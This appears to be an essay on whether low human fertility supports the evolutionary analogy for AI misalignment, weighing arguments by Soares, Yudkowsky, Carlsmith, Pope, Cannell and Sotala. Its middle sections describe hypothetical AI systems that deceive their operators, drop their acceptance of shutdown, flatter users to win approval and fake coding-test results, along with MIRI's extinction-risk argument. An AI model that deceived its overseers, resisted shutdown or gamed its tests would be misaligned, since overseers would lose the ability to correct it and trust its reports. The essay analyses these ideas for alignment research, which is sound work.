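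Long-term fitness rose with the number of children in nearly a straight line, right up to the largest families. Its correlation was 0.84 with number of children and 0.97 with number of grandchildren. People without children have no direct descendants, so the line starts at zero, and someone with five children had about three times the fitness of someone with the average of 1.7.

This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the defence. Nobody assigned family sizes at random, and unusually healthy parents may have had both more children and children who did better, which would hide some of the disadvantages of a large family. Sweden also had no war on its soil and no famine in those years. Perhaps wealth protects a family line in a catastrophe that comes once in several centuries, and data on four generations of Swedes could not show this. But a defender who argues this would also have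 to explain how paying for a child's university education prepares the family for such a catastrophe.

Kaplan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. For most of human history, parents who gave their children skills and standing also improved the children's chances of surviving and having families, so selection favoured the desire to provide them. In a modern economy, there is almost no limit to how much education a child can use, while nearly all children survive whatever their parents spend. Skills and status were once proxies for grandchildren, but parents now keep investing in them long after this stops adding descendants, and have fewer grandchildren as a result. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (2026) models households that maximise what their children will produce as workers, and so pay for schooling. If these households maximised the number of children instead,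 the best amount of schooling would be zero.

### Status, sex and children

Sexual desire and the desire for status have not faded along with births. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, collected information from men in Quebec about their status, children and sex lives. Higher-status men had no more children than other men, but they had more sex, and Pérusse estimated how many conceptions this would have caused without contraception. If *p* is the chance of conception each time, and a man has sex *Pᵢ* times with partner *i*, the estimate adds up, over all his partners,

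1 − (1 − *p*)^*Pᵢ*

A man can expect more conceptions from sex with a second partner than from more sex with the first, because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive again. If the chance of conception is 2% each time, a man who has sex 100 times with one partner can expect 0.87 conceptions, compared with 1.59 if he has sex 25 times with each of four partners.

Pérusse reported that status explained up to 62% of the differences in this estimate, and concluded that higher status would still bring men more children without contraception and monogamy. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, points out that the sample of 433 came from acquaintances of students at two universities, and that some subgroups had as few as 8 members. Across the whole sample the correlation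 was 0.16, so status explained less than 3% of the differences.

Kanazawa then looked for the same pattern in the General Social Survey, a large national survey in the United States. Among more than 12,000 men, income had only a very slight, negative correlation with number of children. But in a smaller group of 3,181, men with higher incomes reported more sexual partners and more frequent sex, even after Kanazawa allowed for age, race, marriage and religion. Income and these other factors together explained only about 4% of the differences in number of partners and 15% of those in frequency of sex. The pattern therefore seems real but weak, and the evidence for it depends on men telling interviewers the truth about sex.

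The surveys show that men can pursue status and sex with some success and have no more children as a result. Neither study can show what would happen without contraception, since people who expected a pregnancy might behave differently. And the link between status and births has not disappeared everywhere. In the Uppsala group, men from families of higher social position had more children than other men, mainly because fewer of them were childless.

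### The sperm bank

Sperm donation is harder to reconcile with the idea that men try to maximise descendants. A donor's child carries half of his genes, just like a child he raises himself, and other people pay for the upbringing. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children, more than 300 times the average in the Uppsala group. Historical accounts credit a few powerful rulers with close to 1,000 children, but donating sperm doesn't require a ruler's power.

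Most countries would not let a donor father this many children. In Britain, clinics may use one man's sperm for at most ten families. But even ten extra children would multiply the average man's total several times, and donating requires only some medical tests and a series of clinic visits. Clinics turn away many applicants because of their health or the quality of their sperm, so the number of donors understates how many men are willing. Even so, few men apply, and clinics in several countries have trouble finding enough donors.

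Most men understand how sperm donation works, but it doesn't offer what they want. Many would like to have a child, but usually one they will know and look after.

### People still want children

People still care about having descendants. Sear and colleagues note that women in low-fertility countries tend to say they want more children than they end up having. Kaplan and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to delay. People spend years on education, work and finding a suitable partner, then find they have started too late to have the family they wanted. If so, a low birth rate partly reflects people's failure to get what they want, as well as a change in what they want.

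Some births are also accidents. Sear and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of all pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned, so the number of births can overstate or understate how many children people want. But Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan's 2014 comparison of European surveys found that most people considered two children ideal. If everyone had the family they wanted, fertility in Europe would rise to around replacement, still far below the Hutterite average.

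A few people do aim for many descendants. A reader commenting on the Bet On It blog post *American Fertility Still Runs in Families* recalls a father of 11 who wanted each of his children to have 11 as well. That would have given him 121 grandchildren, but he had 52.

### Why low fertility may not last

That family's children had 4.7 children each on average, far fewer than their father but many more than most people. Family size runs in families, and some of the resemblance is genetic. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants explain about 10% of the differences between women in number of children, and twin studies often give higher figures. The rest of the resemblance could come from religion, income or growing up with many siblings.

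Any inherited trait that affects how many children people have is subject to selection, and geneticists can now observe this selection as it happens. In 2016 Jonathan Beauchamp studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, and found that those with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling had slightly fewer children. The effect was equivalent to about six weeks less schooling per generation, far smaller than the actual increase in schooling over the same period. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found that, among about 130,000 Icelanders, people with more of these variants also tended to have fewer children and to have them later.

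A trait that reduces fertility in one country may not do so in another. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* found that among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those who scored higher on tests for military service went on to have more children. Ability scores differ from genetic variants for schooling, so the Swedish and Icelandic results could both be right.

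If selection is still acting, it could eventually raise fertility again. With contraception, a strong sex drive no longer reliably leads to children, but a strong wish for children does, so the genes of people who want large families should become more common. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries where it had already fallen would settle around a long-term average. In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page replaced this assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. The model gave rising fertility and a larger world population.

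Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose 100 women have an average of 1.6 children each, as follows:

| Children per woman | Number of women | Children born |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |

The average woman has 1.6 children, but the average child grows up in a family of 2.25, because large families contribute more children and childless women contribute none. If children inherit a tenth of that 0.65 difference, the next generation will average about 0.065 more children per woman. At that rate, if nothing else changed, the average would take nearly eight generations, or about 230 years, to get back to 2.1. If they inherit a fifth, it would take about 115 years.

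Those periods are short by evolutionary standards, but long for a society to stay the same. Singapore's fertility rate fell by 0.37 in a decade, almost as much as selection would restore in three generations at the faster rate. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that 219 of the 236 countries they analysed have a country-specific downward trend, and that none of these trends is levelling off. Selection may already be raising fertility, but if so, other changes are lowering it by more.

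The inheritance of family size could also weaken as conditions change. Genes that made people likely to have many children in 1850 may have done so by improving health, while those that do so today may make people want babies or start having them early. Other genes may matter in 2100. Communities known for large families can also change, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since their peak. Selection could plausibly raise birth rates again, but nobody can say with confidence when, or whether other changes would prevent it.

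People today are very far from maximising descendants, and this matters for the analogy even if birth rates later recover. They know how to have several times as many children as they do, and doing so would not leave them with fewer grandchildren. Whether the size of the human population still counts as a success for selection is a separate question. But people also don't behave as if they were indifferent to having descendants. Raising a child takes nearly twenty years and a large share of a family's income, and reliable contraception lets people avoid it at almost no cost. If they didn't care about having children, nearly all births would be accidents. Instead, most people still choose to have a child or two, and many wish they had had another.

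## The argument from human evolution to AI misalignment

Getting from people's small families to a conclusion about AI takes several steps, which writers on the subject often run together. Taken one at a time, they are:

1. Natural selection scored our ancestors only by the descendants they left.
2. The minds it produced pursue proxies, such as sweetness, sex and status, which used to go together with descendants.
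3. When people gained new abilities and options, many of these proxies stopped leading to descendants, and people went on pursuing them.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that caused this.
5. So a capable AI system will pursue proxies for its training objective, and will diverge from what its developers wanted once it gains new options.

Some writers then add a claim about how bad this would be:

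6. If the system is far more capable than people, its divergent goals will leave no room for them.

Proponents have made the argument with very different degrees of confidence. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a system "pseudo-aligned" if it appears to share the training objective on its training data but not elsewhere, and they used humans only to illustrate how that could happen. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draws a general conclusion from the human case. It argues that natural selection had a "very exact, very simple" target and still produced people who pursue fragile correlates of it, so training for a target does not generally produce a mind that aims at it.

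Chapter four of Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds that the result would be hard to predict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the chapter's examples include the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch, and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Someone who knew only that selection favours survival and reproduction would be unlikely to predict either. An AI system trained to win people's approval might likewise come to prefer something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

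### The claims about people

The evidence for the first three steps is fairly good, although critics dispute how to describe it. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist named Simplicia objects to the word "only" in step 1. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows the farmer picks are the ones that leave calves. By the same standard, selection trained people to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and people do want roughly those things. Simplicia thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Perhaps they could, but only by studying the humans, because these drives would be very hard to work out from fitness alone.

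Yudkowsky and Soares tried to measure the mismatch in step 2 with an online poll, described in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, part of their book's supplement. A "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. You will never meet the children, and their parents have agreed. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, about 49% said no. At $10,000, far less than the cost of raising a child, only 30% said yes. The offer is genetically equivalent to having about 43,500 children, since a parent passes on 23 chromosomes to each child. Yudkowsky and Soares give the figure as 21,739 because they divide a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

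Step 3 depends on people having created the new options themselves. A colder climate can also separate a drive from what it used to achieve, but people changed their own surroundings in pursuit of their drives. They liked sweet and fatty food, so they invented foods sweeter and fattier than anything their ancestors could find. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes this as a small difference between what people pursued and what selection favoured that became large when technology improved. A capable AI system that can invent things would change its own situation in a similar way.

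### What AI training would need to share with selection

Step 4 needs the most support, because the two processes could be alike in many ways without sharing the causes of the mismatch.

One cause clearly carries over to AI training. Natural selection responded to what creatures did, whatever their reasons, and most AI training does the same. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training a system to paint a barn red. It might come to like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm or approving looks from its owner, and any mixture of these could produce a red barn. The developers cannot tell from the score alone which mixture they have.

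MIRI also points out that deep learning and natural selection both find simple solutions that work and build on them, although deep learning is much less random. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels, whose ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could understand why stored food would help. Selection gave those ancestors an urge to hide nuts instead of a plan for the winter. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that chatbots acquired an urge to flatter users in much the same way, because flattery often earned reward during training. Flattery looks like a proxy for helpfulness, but a system that had learned to aim directly at users' approval would also flatter them.

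A third cause, the creature's ignorance of the goal, may not apply to AI. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model learns early on what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" from a vast amount of human writing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this makes such concepts more likely to shape what the model wants. Knowing what someone wants doesn't guarantee wanting it too. But people developed their drives long before they had the concept of fitness, whereas a language model learns the relevant concepts before developers reward it for behaving well. Human history therefore provides no example of a mind that understood the intended goal early enough to adopt it from the start.

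AI training also provides more feedback than natural selection did. Simplicia argues that selection only changed how common each gene was, so the drives it produced depended on many accidents of our ancestors' surroundings. Developers can show a network billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves far less room for a strange solution. Doomimir, the dialogue's pessimist, replies that developers then train the same network with reinforcement learning. Simplicia considers this safe enough if the network gets most of its abilities from imitating people and reinforcement learning only steers it a little, often with a penalty for straying too far from what it would have said before. But Simplicia would worry if the abilities themselves came from reinforcement learning, so this defence weakens as developers rely more on that stage.

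Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and AI training differ, but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they argue that people's capacity for love and friendship came from features of human evolution that gradient descent lacks, including life among hunter-gatherers who had to cooperate, compete and find mates. On this view, an AI system is less likely than an evolved creature to end up with goals we would recognise. They may be right, but the differences they describe also make human evolution a weaker guide to what AI training will produce.

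Another version of the story replaces natural selection with a deliberate designer but still gives people options their ancestors lacked. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, imagines a designer named Ev who writes the human brain's learning algorithm and innate drives 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to have many descendants, so she makes injuries painful and sugar pleasant, tests the design in Africa, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds on a screen. Ev chose the drives herself and let each brain learn the rest, which is closer to what a developer does than natural selection is. This version therefore avoids the objection that genes only build a learner. It also shows that developers could do better than Ev, who stayed away for 100,000 years, by watching their systems and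 stepping in.

### Why abilities might carry over when goals do not

Stepping in may not help if a system changes too much at once. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point become good at subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering, just as people reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and expects the system's good behaviour to fail at about the same time. The system need not rewrite its own code first, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

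Soares invents a company called OpenMind to show how reassuring things might look beforehand. OpenMind trains an AI system in many video games and simulated environments, where it learns to pursue objectives described in plain English. The system lets certain characters remove it from a game, which the company treats as practice for being switched off, and it answers moral questions well. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. When the system's abilities improve sharply, the lessons about thinking accurately still hold, but the lesson about accepting shutdown doesn't, and the system starts deceiving its operators when that is useful.

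Soares expects this difference because abilities and goals receive different kinds of correction. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which the review quotes at length, Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at a goal that merely happened to fit the training. Suppose an AI system designs bridges and has learned to want its clients' approval. If it is wrong about the strength of steel, a bridge falls down, and the system can learn from the collapse. If it discovers that it can win approval more easily by flattering clients than by building good bridges, nothing corrects it, because by its own standard it hasn't made a mistake.

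Many kinds of training also teach the same skills. A system that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to corner the market in malaria drugs both need to understand the parasite, plan ahead and notice their errors. Soares compares good thinking to a well that minds slide into from many directions. In his analogy, the mind's goal is a "free parameter", and no similar well pulls it towards what the developers want. Improved skills can even undermine earlier training. A system that has learned to accept shutdown may work out that it cannot finish anything once it is switched off, and if its acceptance was just a habit, the new reasoning may override it.

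During training, developers can correct behavior that the world does not correct, for instance by giving flattery a low reward. But they can do this only in situations they have set up and can judge. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that keeps learning and inventing without close supervision, and much weaker for one whose work competent people keep checking.

Soares predicts that AI abilities will jump and that goals won't keep up, and critics have attacked both claims. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. Each generation of animals learns over billions of steps, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the generation dies. Humans found a way to pass on much more of it. Language models already learn from what others have written, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar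 jump from them. The review replies that passing on ideas is not enough, because progress also requires someone to judge which ideas are good and build on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. The review predicts a large change when AI systems can do this in every field, though probably over a couple of years and not within a single training run.

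The speed matters because a slow change would give developers time to notice and correct drifting goals in weaker systems. A slow change would not help if those systems showed no sign of the problem.

Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge dispute the claim about goals. They argue that alignment should carry over further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Almost everybody opposes making a plague that could kill millions, though almost nobody knows how to make one. An AI system that had learned people's preferences could apply this one long before it understood the biology. I think the disagreement is more about motivation than knowledge.

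Both sides expect a capable system to know what people want but disagree about whether it would still act on that knowledge after its ideas and options changed greatly.

Soares admits that the forecast is hard to test. He says that a model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, just as chimpanzees' skill at following human cues doesn't suggest that smarter chimpanzees would give up hunger for the sake of fitness. He might change his mind if researchers gained a real technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't say which thresholds.

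### Wishes about options nobody can imagine

The plague example works because people can imagine a plague. But a designer may have no wishes about an option that has never occurred to anyone. The review's example is whether Ev would be pleased if people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule that carried the same traits. Her original design doesn't settle this, because the question never came up.

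The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer bases his argument in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* on this difficulty. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and presents seven imaginary memoirs by the humans. In one, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start dying. In another, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms, because they cannot understand what a farm is.

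Safer instructions also leave most of the humans' abilities unused. If the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use a fungicide. If they must work out what the ants would want if ants understood more, they end up with a council debating whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

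Conitzer assumes that the humans follow their instructions, without considering how they came to follow them, so his argument isn't about natural selection. It involves a designer whose stated wishes can fall short, which human evolution lacks. A developer could completely solve the problem in step 5, getting a system that wants exactly what its training rewarded, and still face the problem that the developer's stated wishes fall short. How serious this problem is depends on how far AI systems surpass us. Unlike ants, people can ask for an explanation, and if they could follow it with enough time and help, they could still make many of the decisions themselves.

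### From different goals to catastrophe

Step 6 needs its own argument. MIRI's is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more control. People use land, energy and food that a superintelligent system could put to other uses, and they might build a rival system. Even a system that did not treat people as a threat might make the Earth uninhabitable with the waste heat from its machinery. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon.

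None of this reasoning involves natural selection, and the human case does little to support it. Selection had no interests for people to damage. People pursued their own drives and still became far more numerous, so their divergence did not even eliminate the reproductive success that selection had favored. Most people also don't pursue one drive to the exclusion of all others. For example, they eat until they are full and then do something else.

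People have harmed other species. As AI Frontiers recounts, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most of us would like orangutans to thrive, yet we destroy their forests because we want the land. This is a reasonable comparison for what a more capable species may do to a weaker one, but it is a different analogy from the argument from evolution. Here orangutans take the place of people, while in the argument from evolution natural selection takes the place of the developers. Orangutans did not train us, so their fate is not evidence about whether training gives a system the wrong goals. Our use of contraception, in turn, does not show what a system with the wrong goals would do to people.

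Carlsmith points out that step 6 also assumes the system cares about long-term outcomes and pursues them extremely hard. He agrees that even slightly wrong goals of that kind could lead to a worthless future. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, whatever else they want. He thinks whether a system seizes power depends on how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it wants to avoid failing, and how much it wants the power. A system with odd tastes and a firm aversion to deceiving people might never try to seize power. Carlsmith still thinks relying on such an aversion is extremely dangerous in a system smarter than people.

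Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a few good values would not be enough. They argue that people would do well after a superintelligence remade the world only if flourishing people were part of the outcome it most preferred among those it could reach. This follows if the system chooses among whole futures, and Carlsmith wants developers to avoid building systems that do. MIRI doubts they can avoid this, because it thinks solving long, difficult problems requires much the same persistence as pursuing a goal. The dispute is about how capable AI systems plan, so evidence about human birth rates cannot settle it.

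### How much can one case show?

Human evolution proves that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants others. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which is critical of the argument, accepts this. Humans are intelligent and can understand evolution but still want other things, so a system clever enough to know what its developers meant need not want the same thing. But this doesn't show how often such a mismatch occurs. When Doomimir says he has refuted the belief that training on a reward always produces a mind that pursues the reward, Simplicia replies that the belief sounds really dumb and that she never held it.

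A bolder use of the human case is to predict what will happen with AI. Doomimir defends this because evolution is our only example of an optimising process that produced general intelligence. But one example is weak evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose you have no idea how often such processes produce minds with divergent goals, and treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After you see one divergence in one case, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another at two in three. If you also think it only half likely that AI training is the same kind of process, and would otherwise have said 50%, your estimate falls to about 58%, which is an alarming risk but nowhere near certainty.

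The answer also depends on which examples count as evidence. Simplicia points out that developers routinely and successfully train networks for very specific tasks. In one case, researchers looked inside a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and found that it had learned a method for modular addition. Doomimir accepts that training can work well for arithmetic, but denies that this is much evidence about training a mind to be friendly. He may be right, but the same caution applies to predicting an AI system's goals from human evolution.

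*The Evolution Argument Sucks* supports this objection with an example about wars. If most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, that is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine this way, because even poor direct evidence about that war is far more informative than facts about wars in general. Similarly, the essay argues that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but people can now train AI systems and see how they behave in unfamiliar situations. It also describes a comparison with animals that proved misleading. In animals, intelligence and goals seem always to go together, so in 2015 the essay's author expected any AI system capable of intelligent behaviour to have obvious goals. Chatbots then learned to hold intelligent conversations while showing little sign of having goals.

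Defenders answer that the direct evidence mostly comes from the wrong conditions. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that prehistoric humans would also have looked well suited to passing on their genes, but their descendants invented birth control. They argue that because developers have trained chatbots to seem friendly, we should expect friendly behaviour in ordinary use whether or not the chatbots have strange drives underneath. They think unusual situations are more revealing, and cite models that faked the results of coding tests, or encouraged users' delusions despite being able to explain why that was harmful.

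This reply is a good reason not to be reassured by ordinary use, but it doesn't make evolution the better guide, because the faked tests and encouraged delusions are themselves direct evidence about AI. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count such failures as a sign that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easier. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that today's models may differ greatly from a superintelligence. If they do, we can learn less from the models' failures as well as their successes, but the human case is even less like a superintelligence than the models are.

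Researchers can also use the analogy to check whether the causes of the mismatch in humans are present in AI training. This doesn't require any claim about how similar the two processes are overall. One reader commenting on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says the underlying argument never needed evolution, because you can't tell from a good score how a system achieved it, so you can't safely infer what the system will do elsewhere. On this view, evolution is one piece of evidence for a point that researchers can test directly on AI systems.

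The analogy is useful as a prompt only if it leads to specific questions. A commenter on Soares's essay observes that any method that solves alignment will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so the human example cannot show which methods will fail. Developers have to check each method against each cause of misalignment. For example, more detailed feedback leaves a system less room to settle on a proxy, but if the feedback still scores only behaviour, two systems with different goals can earn the same score. Tools that reliably showed developers a network's goals would address that cause, and natural selection had nothing like them.

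## Why the same history gives grounds for hope

If the programmer in the thought experiment only counted descendants and ignored what people wanted, humans would look like the best design so far. A few million foragers have become more than eight billion people. Several writers think this history, usually told as a warning, is a success story, although they disagree about what succeeded.

### Eight billion people

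Jacob Cannell makes the boldest version of this case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He scores species on evolutionary success, giving a typical great ape species 1 and humans more than 10,000. There are only about 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so people outnumber them by between 27,000 and 80,000 to one. Cannell argues that the biological counterpart of an AI catastrophe would be a species that became intelligent and then died out because its members lost interest in reproducing. The human population instead grew enormously after humans became intelligent.

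Cannell accuses Soares of criticising one part of the design and ignoring how well the whole works. No individual needs to think about gene copies as long as enough people have enough children. Several drives lead people to have children, including sexual desire, love of babies and pride in a family line, so it matters little if one of them fails in many people. If they all began to fail, the genes of the few people who deliberately seek many descendants would become more common.

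Cannell also argues that if intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and we have found none. This is weak evidence, because we would also find no ruins if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build cities, which seems much more likely. Cannell also acknowledges that we could not have observed our own failure, because we would have died out.

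Critics have a more basic objection, which Cannell debated with the writer TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Selection within a species favours genes whose share of the population grows, whatever happens to the population's size. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene will spread through the whole species, even if the species then dies out. A gene that leaves its carriers with slightly fewer offspring than their neighbours but increases everyone's will disappear. If every family doubled in size, no gene's share would change, so a population of eight billion doesn't show that humans do what selection favours.

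Cannell replies that this measure gives absurd results, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would score perfectly if all ten carried it. He adds that humans do well on any sensible measure, so it doesn't matter exactly which one is used. TekhneMakre thinks this makes success too easy, because anyone who looks at what a search produced and then calls that the target will never find a mismatch.

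TekhneMakre explains better how selection works, and most people make little effort to raise their genes' share of the gene pool. But Cannell asks whether the outcome was a disaster, and it plainly wasn't one for a programmer who wanted grandchildren.

### Success as a side effect

It is less clear that people's drives explain the population growth. TekhneMakre argues that people developed technology for their own reasons and became powerful through it, and that a larger population was a temporary side effect. Almost any goal would have had a similar result. A composer with no interest in descendants still has to eat and avoid disease and predators, and her genes survive as long as she does.

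The same difficulty affects a broader claim by the AI risk researcher Katja Grace in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). Grace agrees that people could have fifty children and don't. But she suggests that selection in the widest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity, which may one day spread to other galaxies, is doing "astonishingly well" by that standard. One reader replied that people unsurprisingly pursue survival and expansion, because these help with almost any goal. He would feel much more hopeful about AI if developers wanted something that an AI system would need anyway for its own purposes.

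Developers want something different. A person protects her genes whenever she protects herself, because she carries them inside her. An AI system isn't tied to its developers in this way, so it could keep itself running without keeping them alive.

The success may also look good only because Cannell measures it now. People have only recently learned to edit genes, and nobody can yet move a mind into a computer. Many parents would probably accept thousands of changes to a child's DNA in return for good health, if the child still felt like theirs. If enough people made such choices, the human genes that selection favoured could dwindle while humanity flourished.

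Cannell answers that calling the success temporary assumes what the critics need to prove. He prefers to judge by what has happened so far, and he doubts that everyone would choose to leave biology behind or could afford to. This is a fair reply to confident predictions about the distant future, but a good score today is poor evidence about dangers that have only just become possible. If people start a nuclear war or build an AI system that kills everyone, the human line will end with a score of zero, and nobody could have foreseen this from the earlier population figures.

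### The drives that still work

Children are a better test than survival, because raising them takes a great deal of time and money and does little for most people's other goals. Most people still have children. Kaj Sotala makes a more careful argument from such drives in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023).

Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Pale moths were once the norm in England because birds had trouble seeing them. When factories blackened some cities, dark moths were better camouflaged and became more common, and when the pollution cleared, pale moths took over again. Sotala imagines breeding moths himself, starting with 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. He lets all the pale moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and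 half of the dark ones. In one generation, the gene variant for paleness goes from 60% of all copies to 67.5%. That variant has the higher fitness, but anyone watching would say he was breeding for pale moths.

Selection favoured people who wanted sex, children, food, status and many other things, and who wanted to look after their children. People still want all of these. Even computer games appeal to an old liking for stories, company and a feeling of competence. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them. He suggests that a system trained to care about human values may likewise keep caring about them as its abilities grow.

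An AI system might even do better than people, because developers can keep rewarding the same thing, whereas natural selection often reverses itself. For example, some bacteria gain an advantage by producing a poison together with its antidote. Once all the surviving bacteria have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and selection starts to favour bacteria that have stopped making it.

Sotala also disputes the usual story about contraception. People limited their families long before they had modern methods, often by killing or neglecting newborns. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, parents disposed of about one child in five. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers had to carry small children from camp to camp and generally had fewer of them than farmers, who could put children to work. On this view, people have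 always weighed children against other things and still do, and modern families are small because conditions have changed.

The history is sound, but it doesn't show that people's choices still promote their fitness. A forager who abandoned a newborn may have saved an older child she could not otherwise have carried or fed, and so ended up with more surviving children. Small families in twentieth-century Sweden brought no such benefit. If people weigh children against other things just as their ancestors did, and this no longer leads to more descendants, then a proxy has stopped tracking fitness because the environment changed, as in the usual argument.

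When a reader made a similar point, Sotala largely agreed, and he separated two claims that he thought people often confuse. He accepts that a drive keeps working in its old way after its results have changed, so behaviour may drift an unknown distance from what the selecting process favoured, but he rejects the claim that human history shows this drift will be catastrophic.

The reader thought that unchanged drives can still lead to startling behaviour when they are abstract enough. People feared death and felt sympathy for the sick for thousands of years without getting rid of smallpox, and then eradicated it within a short time. Sotala replied that people from the distant past would have understood the wish to destroy a disease, and might have cheered. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office work, but he would recognise our love of sport and our longing for respect.

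Sotala's evidence that drives last is encouraging, but it applies to bad drives as well as good ones. If training gives a system a real concern for people, that concern may well survive a large increase in its abilities, but a taste for approval may survive just as well if training produces that instead. Sotala himself is wary of arguing from evolution to AI at all, and thinks there are more direct arguments for worry.

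### Genes and brains over half a billion years

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller starts the comparison with the first animals that had complex brains. Genes cannot see, hear or plan, and they change only over generations. Yet for about 540 million years they have built brains that can do all three and change much faster, from the honeybee's, with a million neurons, to the human's, with 86 billion. Those brains have mostly gone on finding food, avoiding predators and producing offspring, which has kept the genes in existence. In Miller's analogy, people will be to superintelligent AI roughly as genes are to brains, which suggests that a much more intelligent system can keep serving the slower, simpler one that built it.

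Miller thinks this works partly because animals have many specialised drives. Other animals could easily exploit a single general wish for fitness. In some species, for instance, males court females with gifts that contain no food. Separate drives for feeding, mating and avoiding danger are harder to mislead all at once. He suggests that alignment may also need separate solutions for separate problems, with different safeguards for a robot that looks after children and a system that could attack computer networks.

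Despite this, Miller is not an optimist about AI. The animals alive today descend from those whose drives happened to work. Countless others had drives that led them towards predators or away from fertile mates, and left no descendants. Developers of a dangerous AI system could not tolerate failures on that scale. But the number of failures is a poor guide to how hard the problem is, because selection works by trial and error even on problems an engineer would find easy.

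A more serious weakness is that brains have always depended on genes. An animal cannot leave its body or produce descendants without DNA, and if it never reproduces, its line ends. AI systems will depend on people in a similar way as long as people supply their electricity, make their chips and repair their machines. Miller notes that this dependence would end if AI systems could run and maintain a whole industrial economy by themselves.

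For almost all of those 540 million years, no animal could have abandoned its genes, whatever it wanted. Humans are the first animals able to rewrite their own genes, and have had that ability for only a few decades, so the part of the record that bears on superintelligent AI is very short.

### What people would refuse

Another reason for hope is that people who have never thought about gene copies still love their children, and most would rather have a child of their own than adopt. Evidently, a mind with its own drives can still value much of what the process that shaped it selected for. By the same reasoning, an AI system with some peculiar goals might also care about friendship, art and human happiness.

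Soares accepts that people care about their children, but he uses two hypothetical offers to show how far this is from caring about genes. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better than your feelings at calculating which places are safe and well supplied with food. They would also make whatever changes are needed to keep you equally attractive to partners. A person who wanted only to spread their genes would accept at once. In the second, you would die and your atoms would become a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find this offer horrifying.

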